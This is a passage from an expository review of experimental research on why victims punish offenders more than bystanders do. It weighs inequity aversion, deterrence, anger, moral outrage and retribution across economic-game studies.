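If victims punish because they have less than the thief, they should not punish a thief who remains poorer than they are. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, tested this online with 280 people in the victim's role. Each victim started with 70 cents, and another player could take 20 cents from them. The victim could then pay 10 cents to remove 30 cents from the other player. The other player started with 10, 30 or 70 cents, so the same theft left the thief 20 cents behind the victim, level with the victim or 40 cents ahead.

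Victims punished thieves significantly more than non-thieves only when the theft put the thief ahead. Across all three versions, 24.4% of victims punished a thief and 11.7% punished a player who had taken nothing. Raihani and McAuliffe concluded that losing money is not enough to make people punish and that disadvantage drives punishment. But each of the six groups had only about 47 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of theft in the other two versions. Victims may also have felt that a thief who started with 10 cents had a better excuse than one who started with 70.

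In Marczyk's (2017) *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, participants in an online game could deduct money from another player's payment. They did not reliably punish a player who had created inequality without imposing a cost on anyone. Marczyk concluded that people punish mainly in response to costs, and that inequality has only a secondary influence.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Victims may consider punishing only after they have lost something, and may then be more willing to pay to punish if the offender ended up with more than they did. Relative payoffs could then make victims more likely to punish without being their whole motive. This would not explain why bystanders, who have lost nothing, also punish.

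### Six games with the same people

Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, used a much larger sample to separate these motives. They recruited 2,010 people, in samples chosen to represent the UK and US populations, and each person played six one-shot games in random order. In every game, another player either stole 20 pence or did nothing, and participants decided in advance whether to punish in each case. Punishing cost the participant 10 pence and took 30 from the other player, except in one game where it took 10. Participants were the potential victim in five games and a bystander in the other.

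| Game | After a theft | If the participant punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Thief stays behind | Participant 50, thief 30 | Participant 40, thief 0 |
| Thief draws level | Participant 50, thief 50 | Participant 40, thief 20 |
| Thief draws level, but a computer decides on the theft | Participant 50, thief 50 | Participant 40, thief 20 |
| Thief draws level, and the fine equals the fee | Participant 50, thief 50 | Participant 40, thief 40 |
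| Thief pulls ahead | Participant 50, thief 70 | Participant 40, thief 40 |
| Thief robs a stranger | Participant 100, thief 90, stranger 50 | Participant 90, thief 60, stranger 50 |

In the last game, bystanders remain richer than the thief, so they can't be punishing to catch up. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that no bystander will punish here, even if they dislike being ahead. Punishing reduces the bystander's lead over the stranger from 50 pence to 40 but increases their lead over the thief from 10 to 30, so their total lead grows from 60 pence to 70. Punishing does reduce the inequality between the thief and the stranger, from 40 pence to 10.

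People were more likely to punish players who stole than players who did not. They were also more likely to punish when the theft created inequality. This happened in the game where the thief ended up with more than the participant and in the game where the thief robbed a stranger. The increase when the victim was a stranger suggests that people respond to inequality between others as well as to their own disadvantage.

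Claessens and colleagues then compared each person's twelve decisions with nine rules, each of which corresponds to a motive. They counted someone as following a rule only if all twelve decisions matched it.

| Rule | Whom the rule punishes | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Nobody | 873 | 43.4% |
| Egalitarian | A thief who pulls ahead of the participant or robs a stranger | 136 | 6.8% |
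| Avoid being behind | A thief who pulls ahead of the participant | 129 | 6.4% |
| Norm-enforcing | Anyone who chooses to steal, from the participant or a stranger | 24 | 1.2% |
| Deterrent | Anyone who chooses to steal from the participant | 15 | 0.7% |
| Revenge | Anyone who takes the participant's money, by choice or not | 11 | 0.5% |
| Competitive | Everyone, thief or not, if the fine exceeds the fee | 4 | 0.2% |
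| Seek to be ahead | A thief who draws level, if the fine exceeds the fee | 2 | 0.1% |
| Antisocial | Only players who do not steal | 0 | 0% |
| No exact match | | 816 | 40.6% |

The most common choice was never to punish. Of the 321 people who followed a punishing rule, 265 followed the egalitarian rule or the rule of avoiding being behind, both of which depend on payoffs. Only 24 punished everyone who chose to steal, whoever the victim was.

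The rules also give a rough idea of why people might punish more as victims than as bystanders. Among the people who matched a rule exactly, 319 would punish a thief who robbed them and ended up richer than them, and 164 would punish a thief who robbed a stranger. Of the 155 people who make up the difference, 129 punished only to avoid being behind, and 26 followed the deterrent or revenge rules, which require people to punish thefts from themselves whoever ends up richer. On these figures, relative payoffs would explain most of the difference.

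There are good reasons not to rely on this calculation. It leaves out the 816 people who matched no rule, and a common pattern among them was to punish only the thief who robbed a stranger, the opposite of the usual gap. When Claessens and colleagues added this pattern to a statistical model that allows for occasional mistakes, the estimated share of egalitarians fell and the share of people who avoid being behind rose. The two games also differ in more than the participant's role. A bystander has 100 pence and a victim has 50, so the 10-pence fee takes a smaller share of the bystander's money. The theft also creates a larger inequality when the thief robs a stranger.

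A rule may also not capture the motive it is named after. Someone follows the rule of avoiding being behind if they punish in only one of the twelve decisions, when a thief who already had 50 pence takes more. A person who punishes only the least excusable theft from themselves would make the same choices without envy. The norm-enforcing rule requires people to pay to punish even when the thief remains poorer than they are. Someone who thinks need partly excuses theft could care a great deal about the norm and still not follow that rule.

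Claessens and colleagues note that 38% of participants did not believe their decisions affected anyone's real earnings, although they think this is unlikely to have changed their behaviour. A more important limitation here is that every punisher paid the same fee, so the study could not have detected a gap in severity like the one in Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma.

### Victims and bystanders with equal payoffs

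The most direct way to find out how much of the gap comes from relative payoffs is to compare a victim and a bystander who are equally far behind the offender. Fehr and Fischbacher's dictator game allows this because some bystanders had received nothing from their own dictator. Such a bystander has 50 points and can punish another dictator. If that dictator also passed nothing, he has 150 points and his victim has 50. The victim and the bystander then have the same number of points to spend and would have to spend the same amount to draw level with him, so inequity aversion predicts no gap between them.

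Fehr and Fischbacher's estimates imply that the victim would spend about 24 points and the bystander about 12, so equal payoffs do not close the gap. The gap is slightly larger than with the average bystander, who had received something and would spend about 15 points punishing the same dictator. These figures come from small samples, so relative payoffs could still explain part of the gap. But they are unlikely to explain most of it in this game, even though the model predicted the ratio of the two slopes almost exactly.

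Being behind seems to affect whether people punish, though the evidence is better for victims than for bystanders. Victims punished theft more readily when it put the thief ahead, while bystanders' punishment hardly changed with their own payoff. Relative payoffs probably explain more of the gap in games about small thefts or simple divisions of money, where many participants respond mainly to who has more. In the dictator game, about half of the victim's punishment remains unexplained when payoffs are equal, and must come from something else about being the person the dictator treated unfairly.

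## Do bystanders punish for the victim's sake or to protect themselves?

Even with equal payoffs, victims in Fehr and Fischbacher's dictator game punished about twice as hard as bystanders. A second version of the self-interest account explains this difference as deterrence. Someone who has wronged you once may do it again, and punishment may stop them. On this account, victims have more to gain from punishing than bystanders do, regardless of who currently has more money.

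### Punishment as protection

The self-protection argument is that an offence reveals something lasting about the offender, such as an aggressive character. The offender is therefore likely to mistreat the same victim again and may also mistreat an onlooker. If punishment makes the offender more careful, it is worthwhile whenever the harm it can be expected to spare the punisher is greater than what they give up to punish.

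Suppose that a punisher gives up 5 points to stop an offender from taking another 20 from someone. A victim who sees a 50% chance of being the next target saves 10 points on average by punishing, for a net gain of 5. Each of ten bystanders has a 5% chance of being the target, so punishing saves each one 1 point on average, for a net loss of 4. Together the bystanders would save 10 points if one of them punished, twice what the punisher gives up, but none of them would gain by punishing.

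If there were only two bystanders and each had a 40% chance of being the next victim, either would gain by punishing, but would gain more if the other did it. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and Raihani and Bshary suggest that it may often describe punishment better than a situation in which no individual gains enough to act. Kamei, Sharma and Walker studied bystanders in the UK and India. In the UK, bystanders left some of the punishing to each other, but they punished defectors more when they could also punish fellow bystanders who had not punished a defector. In India, the number of bystanders made no discernible difference.

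In most experiments that compare the two roles, only one person can punish each offender, so bystanders can't leave someone else to pay for the punishment. Punishing also protects nobody in a one-shot anonymous game. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, answer that human psychology evolved in small groups, where a person who mistreated someone in front of you was likely to meet you or your relatives again. On their view, seeing mistreatment still triggers a response that used to be protective, even in people who know they will never meet the offender.

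Krasnow and colleagues call this the deterrence hypothesis. It is a claim about why people have the tendency to punish, so it doesn't require bystanders to calculate anything or feel selfish. A bystander could be sincerely angry on a stranger's behalf, even if that anger exists because it protected the bystander's ancestors. The rival view, which they call the social-benefits hypothesis, is that bystanders punish to keep the group cooperating, whatever the offence implies for them personally.

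Krasnow and colleagues add a benefit that bystanders can get only by punishing offenders themselves. People who let an offence pass may look afraid of the offender, which invites others to exploit them. Across vignettes and economic games with 849 people, Howard and Krasnow's *Inferences from Second and Third Party Punishment* (2017) found that observers were equally reluctant to mistreat bystanders who had punished and victims who had punished. This supports the idea that bystanders can protect themselves by punishing. But if punishing gives victims and bystanders the same protection against onlookers, that benefit can't explain why victims punish more. The difference would then have to come from the victim's greater risk of being the same offender's next target.

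### What bystanders expect for themselves

If bystanders punish to protect themselves, they should use an offence against a stranger to predict how the offender would treat them. Krasnow and colleagues tested this in a dictator game with 119 people, mostly students. The dictator had $10 to divide with a recipient. The punisher had $5, and each dollar spent on punishment removed 20% of what the dictator had kept. Everyone made decisions as a punisher and then as a dictator before learning which role would count.

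A second task measured how much dictators valued the other two players. The dictator made 12 choices, such as whether to keep $10 or give the recipient $20, and then 12 similar choices about the punisher. Punishers guessed these choices for each way the dictator could divide the $10 and earned 25 cents for every correct guess.

Dictators who gave the recipient less also valued the bystander less (a correlation of 0.43), so bystanders could learn something about how much a dictator valued them from what the recipient got. Bystanders expected stingy dictators to value them as little as they valued the recipient, and the less they thought a dictator valued them, the more they spent on punishment.

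These results fit the deterrence hypothesis but don't favour it over its rival. Punishers' guesses about how much the dictator valued the recipient predicted punishment at least as well as their guesses about how much the dictator valued them, and the two sets of guesses were too similar to separate their effects. Bystanders who cared only about the recipient would have produced the same pattern. Participants also made these guesses just before deciding whether to punish, which may have made them think about how the dictator might treat them.

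### When punishers know how the dictator treated them

Krasnow and colleagues' second experiment, with 395 people recruited online, separated the two motives by telling only some punishers how the dictator had treated the punishers themselves. Each dictator divided a separate dollar with each of three other people, and could give 10 or 50 cents each time. Those three could then spend up to 50 cents on punishment. One knew only how the dictator had treated one stranger, another knew about two strangers, and the third knew about one stranger and their own treatment.

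Punishers who knew about only one stranger spent 5 cents more to punish a dictator who had given that stranger 10 cents than to punish one who had given 50 cents. The table gives effect sizes for this and the other results.

| What punishers knew | Effect of their own treatment | Effect of a stranger's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| How the dictator treated one stranger | | 0.37 |
| How the dictator treated two strangers | | 0.25 and 0.34 |
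| How the dictator treated them and one stranger | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Krasnow and colleagues report that how participants were treated themselves had seven times as large an effect on punishment as how the stranger was treated. That figure compares the share of variation in punishment that each explains (19% against 3%). Because variation grows with the square of a difference, the difference in punishment was about three times as large for personal treatment, as the last row shows.

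The researchers conclude that people ignore how a dictator treats others once they know how the dictator treats them. The evidence for this is weaker, because although the effect of 0.17 was not statistically significant, with about a hundred people in each group it is not clearly different from 0.25 or 0.34 either. The experiment shows that people's own treatment matters more to them than a stranger's, but not whether knowing how they are treated makes them care less about how the stranger is treated.

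Each punisher in the last group was the victim of one decision and a bystander to another, so the result shows the victim-bystander gap again, this time within a single choice. It is evidence against the view that people treat offences against strangers and against themselves as interchangeable. It is weaker evidence for deterrence in particular, because people who get angrier when they are wronged themselves would behave the same way. Relative payoffs could also have contributed, because dictators who gave a punisher 10 cents instead of 50 left that punisher 40 cents poorer.

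Krasnow and colleagues also considered whether people punish to advertise their fairness. They objected that the best advertisement would be to punish a dictator who had treated the punisher well and a stranger badly, but people punished such dictators less than dictators who had treated them badly.

Research on other choices offers some support for the deterrence hypothesis. *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment* cites evidence that people prefer to punish those they expect to deal with again. *The psychology of deterrence explains why group membership matters for third-party punishment* applies the same reasoning to groups. However, people also pay for punishment that the offender will never learn of, which can't teach the offender anything.

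### Giving bystanders something else to do

In *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013) question whether bystanders punish much at all. In the standard game, a bystander can only punish or do nothing, so every mistake or idle click counts as punishment. In Krasnow and colleagues' first experiment, for instance, a minority paid to punish dictators who had given away at least half of their money.

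Pedersen and colleagues also object to the strategy method. It presents a series of acts that differ only in how unfair they are, so participants may infer that they should respond more strongly to the worse ones. Participants must also predict their own feelings, which people often do badly. In one experiment that Pedersen and colleagues cite, people expected to be very upset by a racist comment, but those who actually heard one reacted with relative indifference.

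Their own experiment removed these features. Each of 315 students in Miami played at a computer with two other players, who were actually simulated by a program. In the first round, all three had $5, and one player took either $4 or nothing from another. The participant was either the player who could lose money or an onlooker. In the second round, everyone had a new $5, and the participant could give some of it to the player who had been able to take money, keep it all, or pay to reduce that player's money by $4 for each $1 spent. The remaining player was absent and would not see the result.

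After a theft, 21 of 61 victims (34%) and 11 of 65 bystanders (17%) paid to punish the thief. The difference was larger for severe punishment. Thirteen victims (21%) and two bystanders (3%) took at least $4 from the thief, the amount needed to cancel the thief's gain.

Pedersen and colleagues say that bystanders did not punish, which is a little too strong. They compared the money some bystanders removed with the money others gave and found no reliable difference. Eleven people still paid to punish, and Pedersen and colleagues accept that a larger sample might have shown a mild tendency to punish. They suspect that envy would explain it, because bystanders who saw a theft reported more envy than those who saw a fair round, but no more anger once envy was taken into account. In an extra group, 45 bystanders started the first round with $9 and so had as much as the thief. They were less envious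 but did not differ significantly in how much they punished. Because the other bystanders punished so little, this comparison could hardly have shown a decrease.

Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough (2018), in *The Unresponsive Avenger*, extended the argument from money to insults. In five experiments, people insulted by a stranger became angry and punished the stranger. Those who saw a friend insulted did the same, but to a lesser degree. Those who saw someone they didn't know insulted felt modest anger but punished in only one experiment, perhaps to avoid other onlookers' disapproval. Punishing on behalf of friends is compatible with the deterrence hypothesis, since Krasnow and colleagues count the people one values among those whom punishment protects.

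### Do people overestimate their own outrage?

Pedersen and colleagues described their theft game to new participants and asked what they would do, to test whether mistaken predictions could explain earlier results. Of these participants, 538 were recruited online and 394 were Miami students like those who had played the real game. The table gives the share of players who removed at least $4 from a thief and the share of new participants who said they would.

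| Participants | Victims | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Students, real game | 21% | 3% |
| Students, imagined game | 9% | 6% |
| Online participants, imagined game | 21% | 16% |

Victims and bystanders did not differ significantly in either imagined version. Pedersen and colleagues infer that people overestimate how much they would punish on a stranger's behalf, and that the results of earlier experiments could reflect such predictions rather than a real willingness to punish.

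The comparison among students does not support this very well. Bystanders' predictions were only slightly higher than the real rate of punishment by bystanders (6% against 3%, or five people against two), while victims' predictions were less than half the real rate for victims. The gap therefore closed mainly because students underestimated how much they would punish as victims. The much higher figure of 16% comes from online participants, none of whom played the real game.

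Students overestimated how angry they would be as bystanders. On a scale from 0 to 5, and with envy held constant, they predicted 1.43 for a theft from a stranger, whereas real bystanders reported 0.53. Students' predictions of their anger as victims were more accurate, at 1.44 compared with the 1.28 that real victims reported. Few of the students who made predictions as bystanders expected to spend money because of their anger.

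### The reply

In the strategy method, unlike in an imagined game, one of the participant's decisions has real consequences. Jordan and colleagues compared the strategy method with direct response in a real game. In their first experiment, with 323 online bystanders, a dictator with 50 cents gave a recipient either half or nothing, and a bystander could spend up to 10 cents to take three times as much from the dictator. Some bystanders responded after learning what the dictator had done, while others decided in advance how they would respond to each choice.

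| Bystander's starting money | Reacting to the act | Deciding in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 2.33 cents | 2.32 cents |
| 50 cents | 1.63 cents | 1.94 cents |

These are the average amounts that bystanders spent on punishing a dictator who gave nothing. Deciding in advance made no significant difference, including among the 95 people who were fairly confident that the other players were real. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that bystanders who react to a real act punish about half as much as those who decide in advance, or about a third more.

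The experiment also helps answer the complaint that punishment in these games is mostly error. Across all conditions, bystanders spent 2.08 cents punishing a selfish dictator and 0.21 cents punishing a fair one. If they had been clicking at random, fair dictators would have lost about as much as selfish ones. The bystanders who reacted to a single act also couldn't have guessed what the experimenter wanted by comparing a series of better and worse acts.

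Richer bystanders also have more to spend, which could have hidden an effect of envy. Jordan and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 153 bystanders, by doubling both players' starting money, which gave bystanders more to spend without giving them more reason for envy. Bystanders then spent 3.67 cents on punishing a dictator who gave nothing, compared with 3.46 when both players had the smaller amount. When only the dictator had the larger amount, bystanders spent 2.70 cents, a difference that was not significant and was in the opposite direction from what envy predicts. Having more money to spend is therefore unlikely to have hidden an effect of envy, although each group contained only about 50 people.

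Jordan and colleagues did not test every criticism. Their bystanders could still only punish or do nothing, and knew that their role existed so they could punish. Jordan and colleagues suggest that Pedersen and colleagues may have found so little punishment because the theft and the chance to punish took place in separate interactions, and because participants rated their emotions in between. The two designs differ in several ways, so either could be the misleading one.

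Some evidence suggests that bystanders punish less when they have other things to do. Carpenter and Matthews's bystanders had other decisions to make, and few of them punished unless groups could punish each other. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Almenberg and others, who added the option of rewarding the dictator to the standard game. Bystanders still punished a dictator who gave nothing, but only slightly on average, which is less than the standard game would lead one to expect.

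### If the critics are right

If the standard game inflates bystanders' punishment, the true gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment is larger than Fehr and Fischbacher measured. In Pedersen and colleagues' experiment, victims were twice as likely as bystanders to punish at all and about seven times as likely to cancel the thief's gain.

The gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment could also be larger than Fehr and Fischbacher found, because they had both roles use the strategy method, in which people decide in advance how to respond to each possible offence. Jordan and colleagues found no sign that deciding in advance changes what bystanders do, but note that victims in one earlier experiment punished more when they reacted to a real offence. If both findings apply, Fehr and Fischbacher measured bystanders' punishment about correctly but underestimated victims'. However,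 when Stallen and colleagues had both roles react to what seemed to be real thefts, bystanders still spent well over half as much on punishment as victims did, so responding directly does not by itself make bystanders' punishment disappear.

Bystanders pay more to punish an act the further it falls short of a norm, and Fehr and Fischbacher argued that they must therefore be upholding the norm. But a dictator who gives nothing is also a greater threat than one who gives 40 points, so people who punish to protect themselves would pay more to punish the worse act too. To show impartial concern, bystanders would have to punish just as much when they have good reason to think that the offender would treat them well. In Krasnow and colleagues' second experiment, bystanders punished less when they had such a reason.

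The debate continues, and *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice (2026)* supports the moral explanation. Those who share that view have to explain why people's own treatment affected punishment three times as much as a stranger's, and why so few of Pedersen and colleagues' bystanders acted when they could choose what to do. Pedersen and colleagues have to explain why bystanders in Jordan and colleagues' game paid to punish selfishness, even though they were as well off as the dictator and were reacting to a real act.

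The results of Pedersen and colleagues' experiment are also hard to explain with the deterrence hypothesis. Participants knew that the game would last several rounds but not how many, and they could recognize the thief from one round to the next. Onlookers therefore had reason to fear being robbed next, unlike bystanders in a one-shot game. If bystanders punish to protect themselves, these onlookers should have been unusually willing to pay to punish the thief, but only two of the 65 took away as much as the thief had gained.

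## Is the gap due to anger?

The onlookers who hardly punished in Pedersen and colleagues' theft game were also less angry than the victims. This fits the anger account, which holds that people get angrier when they are harmed themselves, and that this greater anger makes them punish more harshly.

An experimenter can test whether harm to oneself produces stronger anger by randomly assigning people to be victims or bystanders of the same offence and asking how angry they are. Testing whether anger produces punishment is harder. Someone who thinks an act is very wrong will probably be angry and want to punish it, so anger and punishment could rise together even if anger had no effect on punishment. Ideally, the experimenter would change how angry people are without changing what they think of the act.

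Even if both steps hold, anger may explain only part of the gap. Suppose that victims rate their anger at 4 and bystanders at 2, and that each point of anger makes people spend 3 more points on punishment. If victims spend 10 points more than bystanders, the difference in anger accounts for 6 of those points, and the other 4 must have a different cause. If anger explained the whole gap, bystanders who were as angry as victims would spend as much on punishment.

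### Personal anger and moral outrage

A victim of unfair treatment may feel both personal anger and moral outrage. Personal anger is a response to harm to oneself or someone one cares about, while moral outrage is a response to the breaking of a moral standard, whoever was harmed. A bystander who doesn't care about the victim can feel only moral outrage.

O'Mara, Jackson and colleagues (2010), in *Will Moral Outrage Stand Up?*, doubt that any measurement can separate moral outrage from personal anger, since people who feel either will say they are angry. They instead varied the causes of anger by excluding either the participant or a stranger from a favourable experience, fairly or unfairly. Moral outrage should make people angry about unfair exclusion even when a stranger suffers it. Participants' reported anger and retaliation pointed to personal anger and revenge, and O'Mara and colleagues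 concluded that other researchers had exaggerated how common and powerful moral outrage is.

Daniel Batson, who worked on that study, had reached a similar view in earlier work. In *Anger at unfairness* (2007), Batson and colleagues found that people were angry when they were treated unfairly themselves, or when the experimenters had led them to feel empathy for another victim, but showed little sign of anger otherwise. Landmann and Hess (2016), in *What elicits third-party anger?*, describe Batson and colleagues' resulting theory that much of what looks like moral outrage is empathic anger, which people feel when someone they care about is harmed. Empathic anger counts as personal anger under the definition above.

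Batson, Chao and Givens (2009) applied the same reasoning to torture. American students read a news story about the torture of either an American or a Sri Lankan soldier. They judged the torture about equally wrong in both cases, but were much angrier when the victim was American. Japanese students likewise became considerably angry about an abduction only when the victim was Japanese rather than Slovenian. In the Japanese article *被害者が同胞だから怒るのか* ("Do people get angry because the victim is one of their own?"), Fukuno (福野) explains how researchers concluded from such results that apparent moral outrage is really personal anger over harm to compatriots.

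The conclusion goes further than the results. The results show that people's relationship to the victim greatly affects their anger, but not that the moral violation has no effect. People might get angry only when there is both a wrong and a victim they care about. An experimenter would have to vary the violation separately from the harm to find out what it contributes.

Landmann and Hess did this with 138 visitors to a university open day in Berlin. Each visitor read a newspaper article about an elderly couple who had invested money on the advice of a bank assistant. In one version, the assistant knew that the fund was unusually risky but earned a bonus for selling it. In another, even experts had not known about the risk. The couple either lost a lot of money or waited until the fund recovered and got everything back. If bystanders get angry because they share the victim's frustration,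 they should be angrier when the couple loses money. If they get angry because of the wrong itself, the assistant's dishonesty should matter more.

Readers' anger depended strongly on the assistant's dishonesty but not significantly on the couple's loss. The loss did affect readers' compassion. A second study with a similar story gave the same result. In a third, about pharmaceutical research, the outcome affected anger less than it affected compassion. Landmann and Hess concluded that a moral violation can make people angry even if it does no serious harm.

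This is good evidence that moral outrage exists, although readers with bank accounts might take an adviser's dishonesty personally. It does not show that outrage is as strong as a victim's anger, because none of the readers had lost money. It also contradicts O'Mara and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Deceiving an elderly couple for a bonus is a worse offence than unfairly leaving a stranger out of something pleasant, and people may get angry on a stranger's behalf only when the offence is fairly serious.

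Moral outrage could motivate both victims and bystanders to punish, with personal anger as an additional motive for victims. Victims would then be angrier overall. This would fit Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough's insult experiments, in which people punished more readily on behalf of a friend than a stranger.

Measurements of bystanders' anger may also be too high. In *People judge third-party anger as a signal of moral character*, Shen, Anderson and Pizarro (2025) report that observers infer people's character from their anger on others' behalf. A bystander who wants to look like a good person therefore has a reason to report more anger than they feel. If bystanders exaggerate their anger more than victims do, the real difference in anger is larger than the difference measured by the questionnaires.

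### Anger, indignation and disgust

Bystanders may also feel a different emotion from victims, rather than a weaker version of the same one. The philosopher Jon Elster distinguished anger, which a person feels when someone damages their interests, from indignation, which they feel when the damage also violates a norm. Carpenter and Matthews adapted this distinction to suggest that anger drives victims' punishment and indignation drives bystanders'.

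They did not measure either emotion. They inferred indignation from the two bystanders who punished in the one-way version of their public goods game, where nobody could expect a favour in return. But these two bystanders could also have been envious, since a free rider in the other group who kept all 25 units and collected a share of the common pot could easily have been richer than they were.

Carpenter and Matthews also found that group members punished some generous contributors, while bystanders punished only people who contributed too little. They infer that anger makes victims enforce conformity, while indignation makes bystanders enforce contributions. However, a generous contributor makes the whole group richer, so it is not obvious why anyone would be angry at one. Punishing such a person looks more like resentment or a wish to bring an exceptional member into line. The pattern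 suggests that victims and bystanders have different motives, but it is weak evidence about which emotions are involved.

In *Disgust and Anger Relate to Different Aggressive Responses to Moral Violations* (2017), Catherine Molho and colleagues found that people reported more anger when a violation was aimed at them and more disgust when it was aimed at somebody else. Anger was associated with a wish to confront or attack the offender, and disgust with a wish to hurt the offender indirectly, for example through gossip. In a later study (2020), they followed 257 people who reported 1,507 norm violations from their daily lives. People were more likely to confront the offender when they had been the victim, and more likely to gossip when they felt disgust.

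If this is right, bystanders in an economic game may be more upset than their spending suggests. Taking points from an offender is closer to confrontation than to gossip, and most games offer no way to warn others or avoid the offender. The daily-life results don't show that emotion caused these responses, though. Victims know more about the offence and have more to gain from an apology or repayment, and either difference could make them confront the offender whatever they feel.

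Outrage may also make bystanders want to help the victim. *I'm So Angry I Could Help You* (2016) presents moral outrage as a motive for compensation in economic games, which researchers had usually attributed to empathy. If bystanders can compensate the victim as well as punish, an angry bystander may spend the money on compensation instead. Victims and bystanders who are equally angry might then punish differently.

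### Punishment the offender never hears about

*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, by Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, comes closest to showing what extra motive victims have. The experiment separates three possible motives for punishment: to deter the offender from further violations, to make the offender suffer for this one, and to change who has more money.

In each game, two investors have 5 Swiss francs each and can entrust the money to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiply each stake by a whole number between two and six. The trustee then decides whether to return nothing, a quarter or half of one investor's multiplied stake, and a computer decides what the other investor gets back. Finally, one of the investors, the punisher, receives another 5 francs and can spend any part of it on punishment, with each franc spent imposing a fine of two francs.

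When the trustee returns nothing, the punisher is a victim if the trustee was deciding the punisher's own return, and a bystander if the trustee was deciding the other investor's. Both cases involve three players. In earlier comparisons, a victim typically faced the offender alone, while a bystander's decision also involved the victim, and people are known to punish differently when they have an audience. Crockett and colleagues also kept the punisher's payoff the same in both roles, in absolute terms and relative to the other players' payoffs.

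The 111 punishers, all men and on average 23 years old, each played 54 such games with different partners. The other players had made their decisions in advance, so the experimenters could show every punisher the same games without deception. At the end, the experimenters drew one game at random and paid out the result.

In some games, the trustee would later learn by letter whether the punisher had reduced his payoff and by how much. In others, he would never be told, and he couldn't work it out from his final payment because he didn't know how much he had received from the investors or how much of it the computer had returned. Punishers had to pass a quiz to show that they understood this. In a further set of games, the computer decided both returns, so the trustee wasn't responsible for anybody's loss.

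The table shows when each motive would lead people to punish a trustee more after a return of nothing than after a fair return.

| Motive | Trustee decides and learns of the punishment | Trustee decides and never learns of it | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payoff comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Victims punished more often than bystanders and spent more on punishment. Both groups punished unfair trustees more than fair ones when the punishment was hidden. The effect sizes for the amount spent were 0.74 for victims and 0.47 for bystanders, though the bystanders' result narrowly missed statistical significance.

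Victims spent more than bystanders on hidden punishment when the trustee had chosen to return nothing (effect size 0.52). When the computer had determined that outcome, the effect size was 0.25 and not statistically significant. The difference between these two gaps was significant (p = 0.033).

The gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment was larger when a trustee had chosen to treat the victim badly than when a computer had made the decision. Payoff comparisons alone can't explain this, because an investor who gets nothing back is just as poor, and just as far behind the trustee, in both cases.

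Deterrence can't explain the gap either, at least as a conscious aim, because the gap appeared even when the trustee would never learn of the punishment. People punished more when the trustee would find out, which suggests that they also wanted to send a message. But this increase was not significantly larger for victims than for bystanders, so the wish to send a message doesn't seem to explain why the two roles differ. Crockett and colleagues point out that sending such a message may itself be retributive, if punishers want the offender to feel bad.

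The results are less clear about how much of the gap comes from retribution. An effect size of 0.25 is small but not zero, so comparisons of payoff may still contribute to the gap. The evidence that intention changes the gap is only moderately strong (p = 0.033), and none of the punishers were women. Hidden punishment also does not refute Krasnow and colleagues' deterrence hypothesis, because that hypothesis is about how the tendency to punish evolved, not what punishers intend.

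### Retribution without anger

Retribution is a reason for punishing, and people can act on it without feeling angry. A judge may calmly impose a heavy fine on a thief because she believes he deserves it. Crockett and colleagues did not measure how angry their punishers were. They measured retribution by subtracting what people spent on punishment after the computer's unfair decisions from what they spent after the trustee's. A calm belief that the trustee deserved punishment would raise that difference as much as anger would.

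Punishers rated their motives afterwards on a five-point scale. On average, the men rated deterrence at 3.06 and retribution at 1.75. Men who put more weight on deterrence also spent more when the trustee would find out (a correlation of 0.42). Men who put more weight on retribution did not spend more on hidden punishment of deliberate unfairness (0.02). Judging from the p-values, these correlations come from only about 45 of the 111 punishers, so the study could have missed a moderate link between stated and actual retribution.

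Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may not understand their own retributive motives or may prefer not to admit to them. Either would be a problem for research that relies on self-reports. If people hide their wish for revenge, they may also hide the anger behind it. Victims would probably do this most, since revenge is less respectable than indignation on someone else's behalf, so self-reports would understate the difference in anger between victims and bystanders.

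### Victims who were less angry

If anger makes victims punish more, victims who stay calm should punish less. In *Compassion meditators show less anger, less punishment, and more compensation of victims*, McCall, Steinbeis and colleagues (2014) tested this by comparing 18 Tibetan Buddhist practitioners with 15 people of similar age who had no experience of meditation. The practitioners had meditated for about 40,000 hours on average, and each had completed a retreat of at least three years.

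Participants played dictator games as a victim and as a bystander, with 13 rounds in each role. The dictator had 100 points and gave away between 10 and 50. The participant had 50 points to spend on punishment, and each point spent took three from the dictator. A computer made the offers, but participants believed they came from people elsewhere in Europe. After the games, participants rated how angry each offer had made them in each role.

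| | Meditators compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Anger as victims | Lower (p = 0.004) |
| Punishment as victims | Lower (p = 0.01) |
| Anger as bystanders | Lower (one-tailed p = 0.03) |
| Punishment as bystanders | No significant difference (p = 0.87) |

The two groups did not differ in how unfair they judged unequal divisions to be. The meditators therefore seem to have agreed that a dictator had treated them badly, but to have been less angry about it and less inclined to punish. This is what the anger account predicts for victims. Across both roles and both groups, each additional point of anger went with about 20% more spending on punishment. Once the researchers controlled for anger, whether someone meditated no longer made a significant difference to this spending.

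The results for bystanders are harder to fit into the account. As bystanders, the meditators again reported less anger than the controls, but they punished about as much. The evidence that they were less angry is weak because it comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given p = 0.06. If they were less angry, something other than anger must have kept their punishment as high as the controls'. McCall and colleagues suggest concern for the norm, since the meditators, as bystanders, matched their punishment more closely than the controls did to how unfair the offer was and to how unfair they judged such an offer to be.

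McCall and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation leaves a puzzle. The meditators punished less as victims than as bystanders, but a dictator who keeps 90 points violates the same norm whoever receives the other 10, so concern for the norm should have made them punish equally in both roles. They may have thought it wrong to act on their own behalf, or may not have minded losing a few cents.

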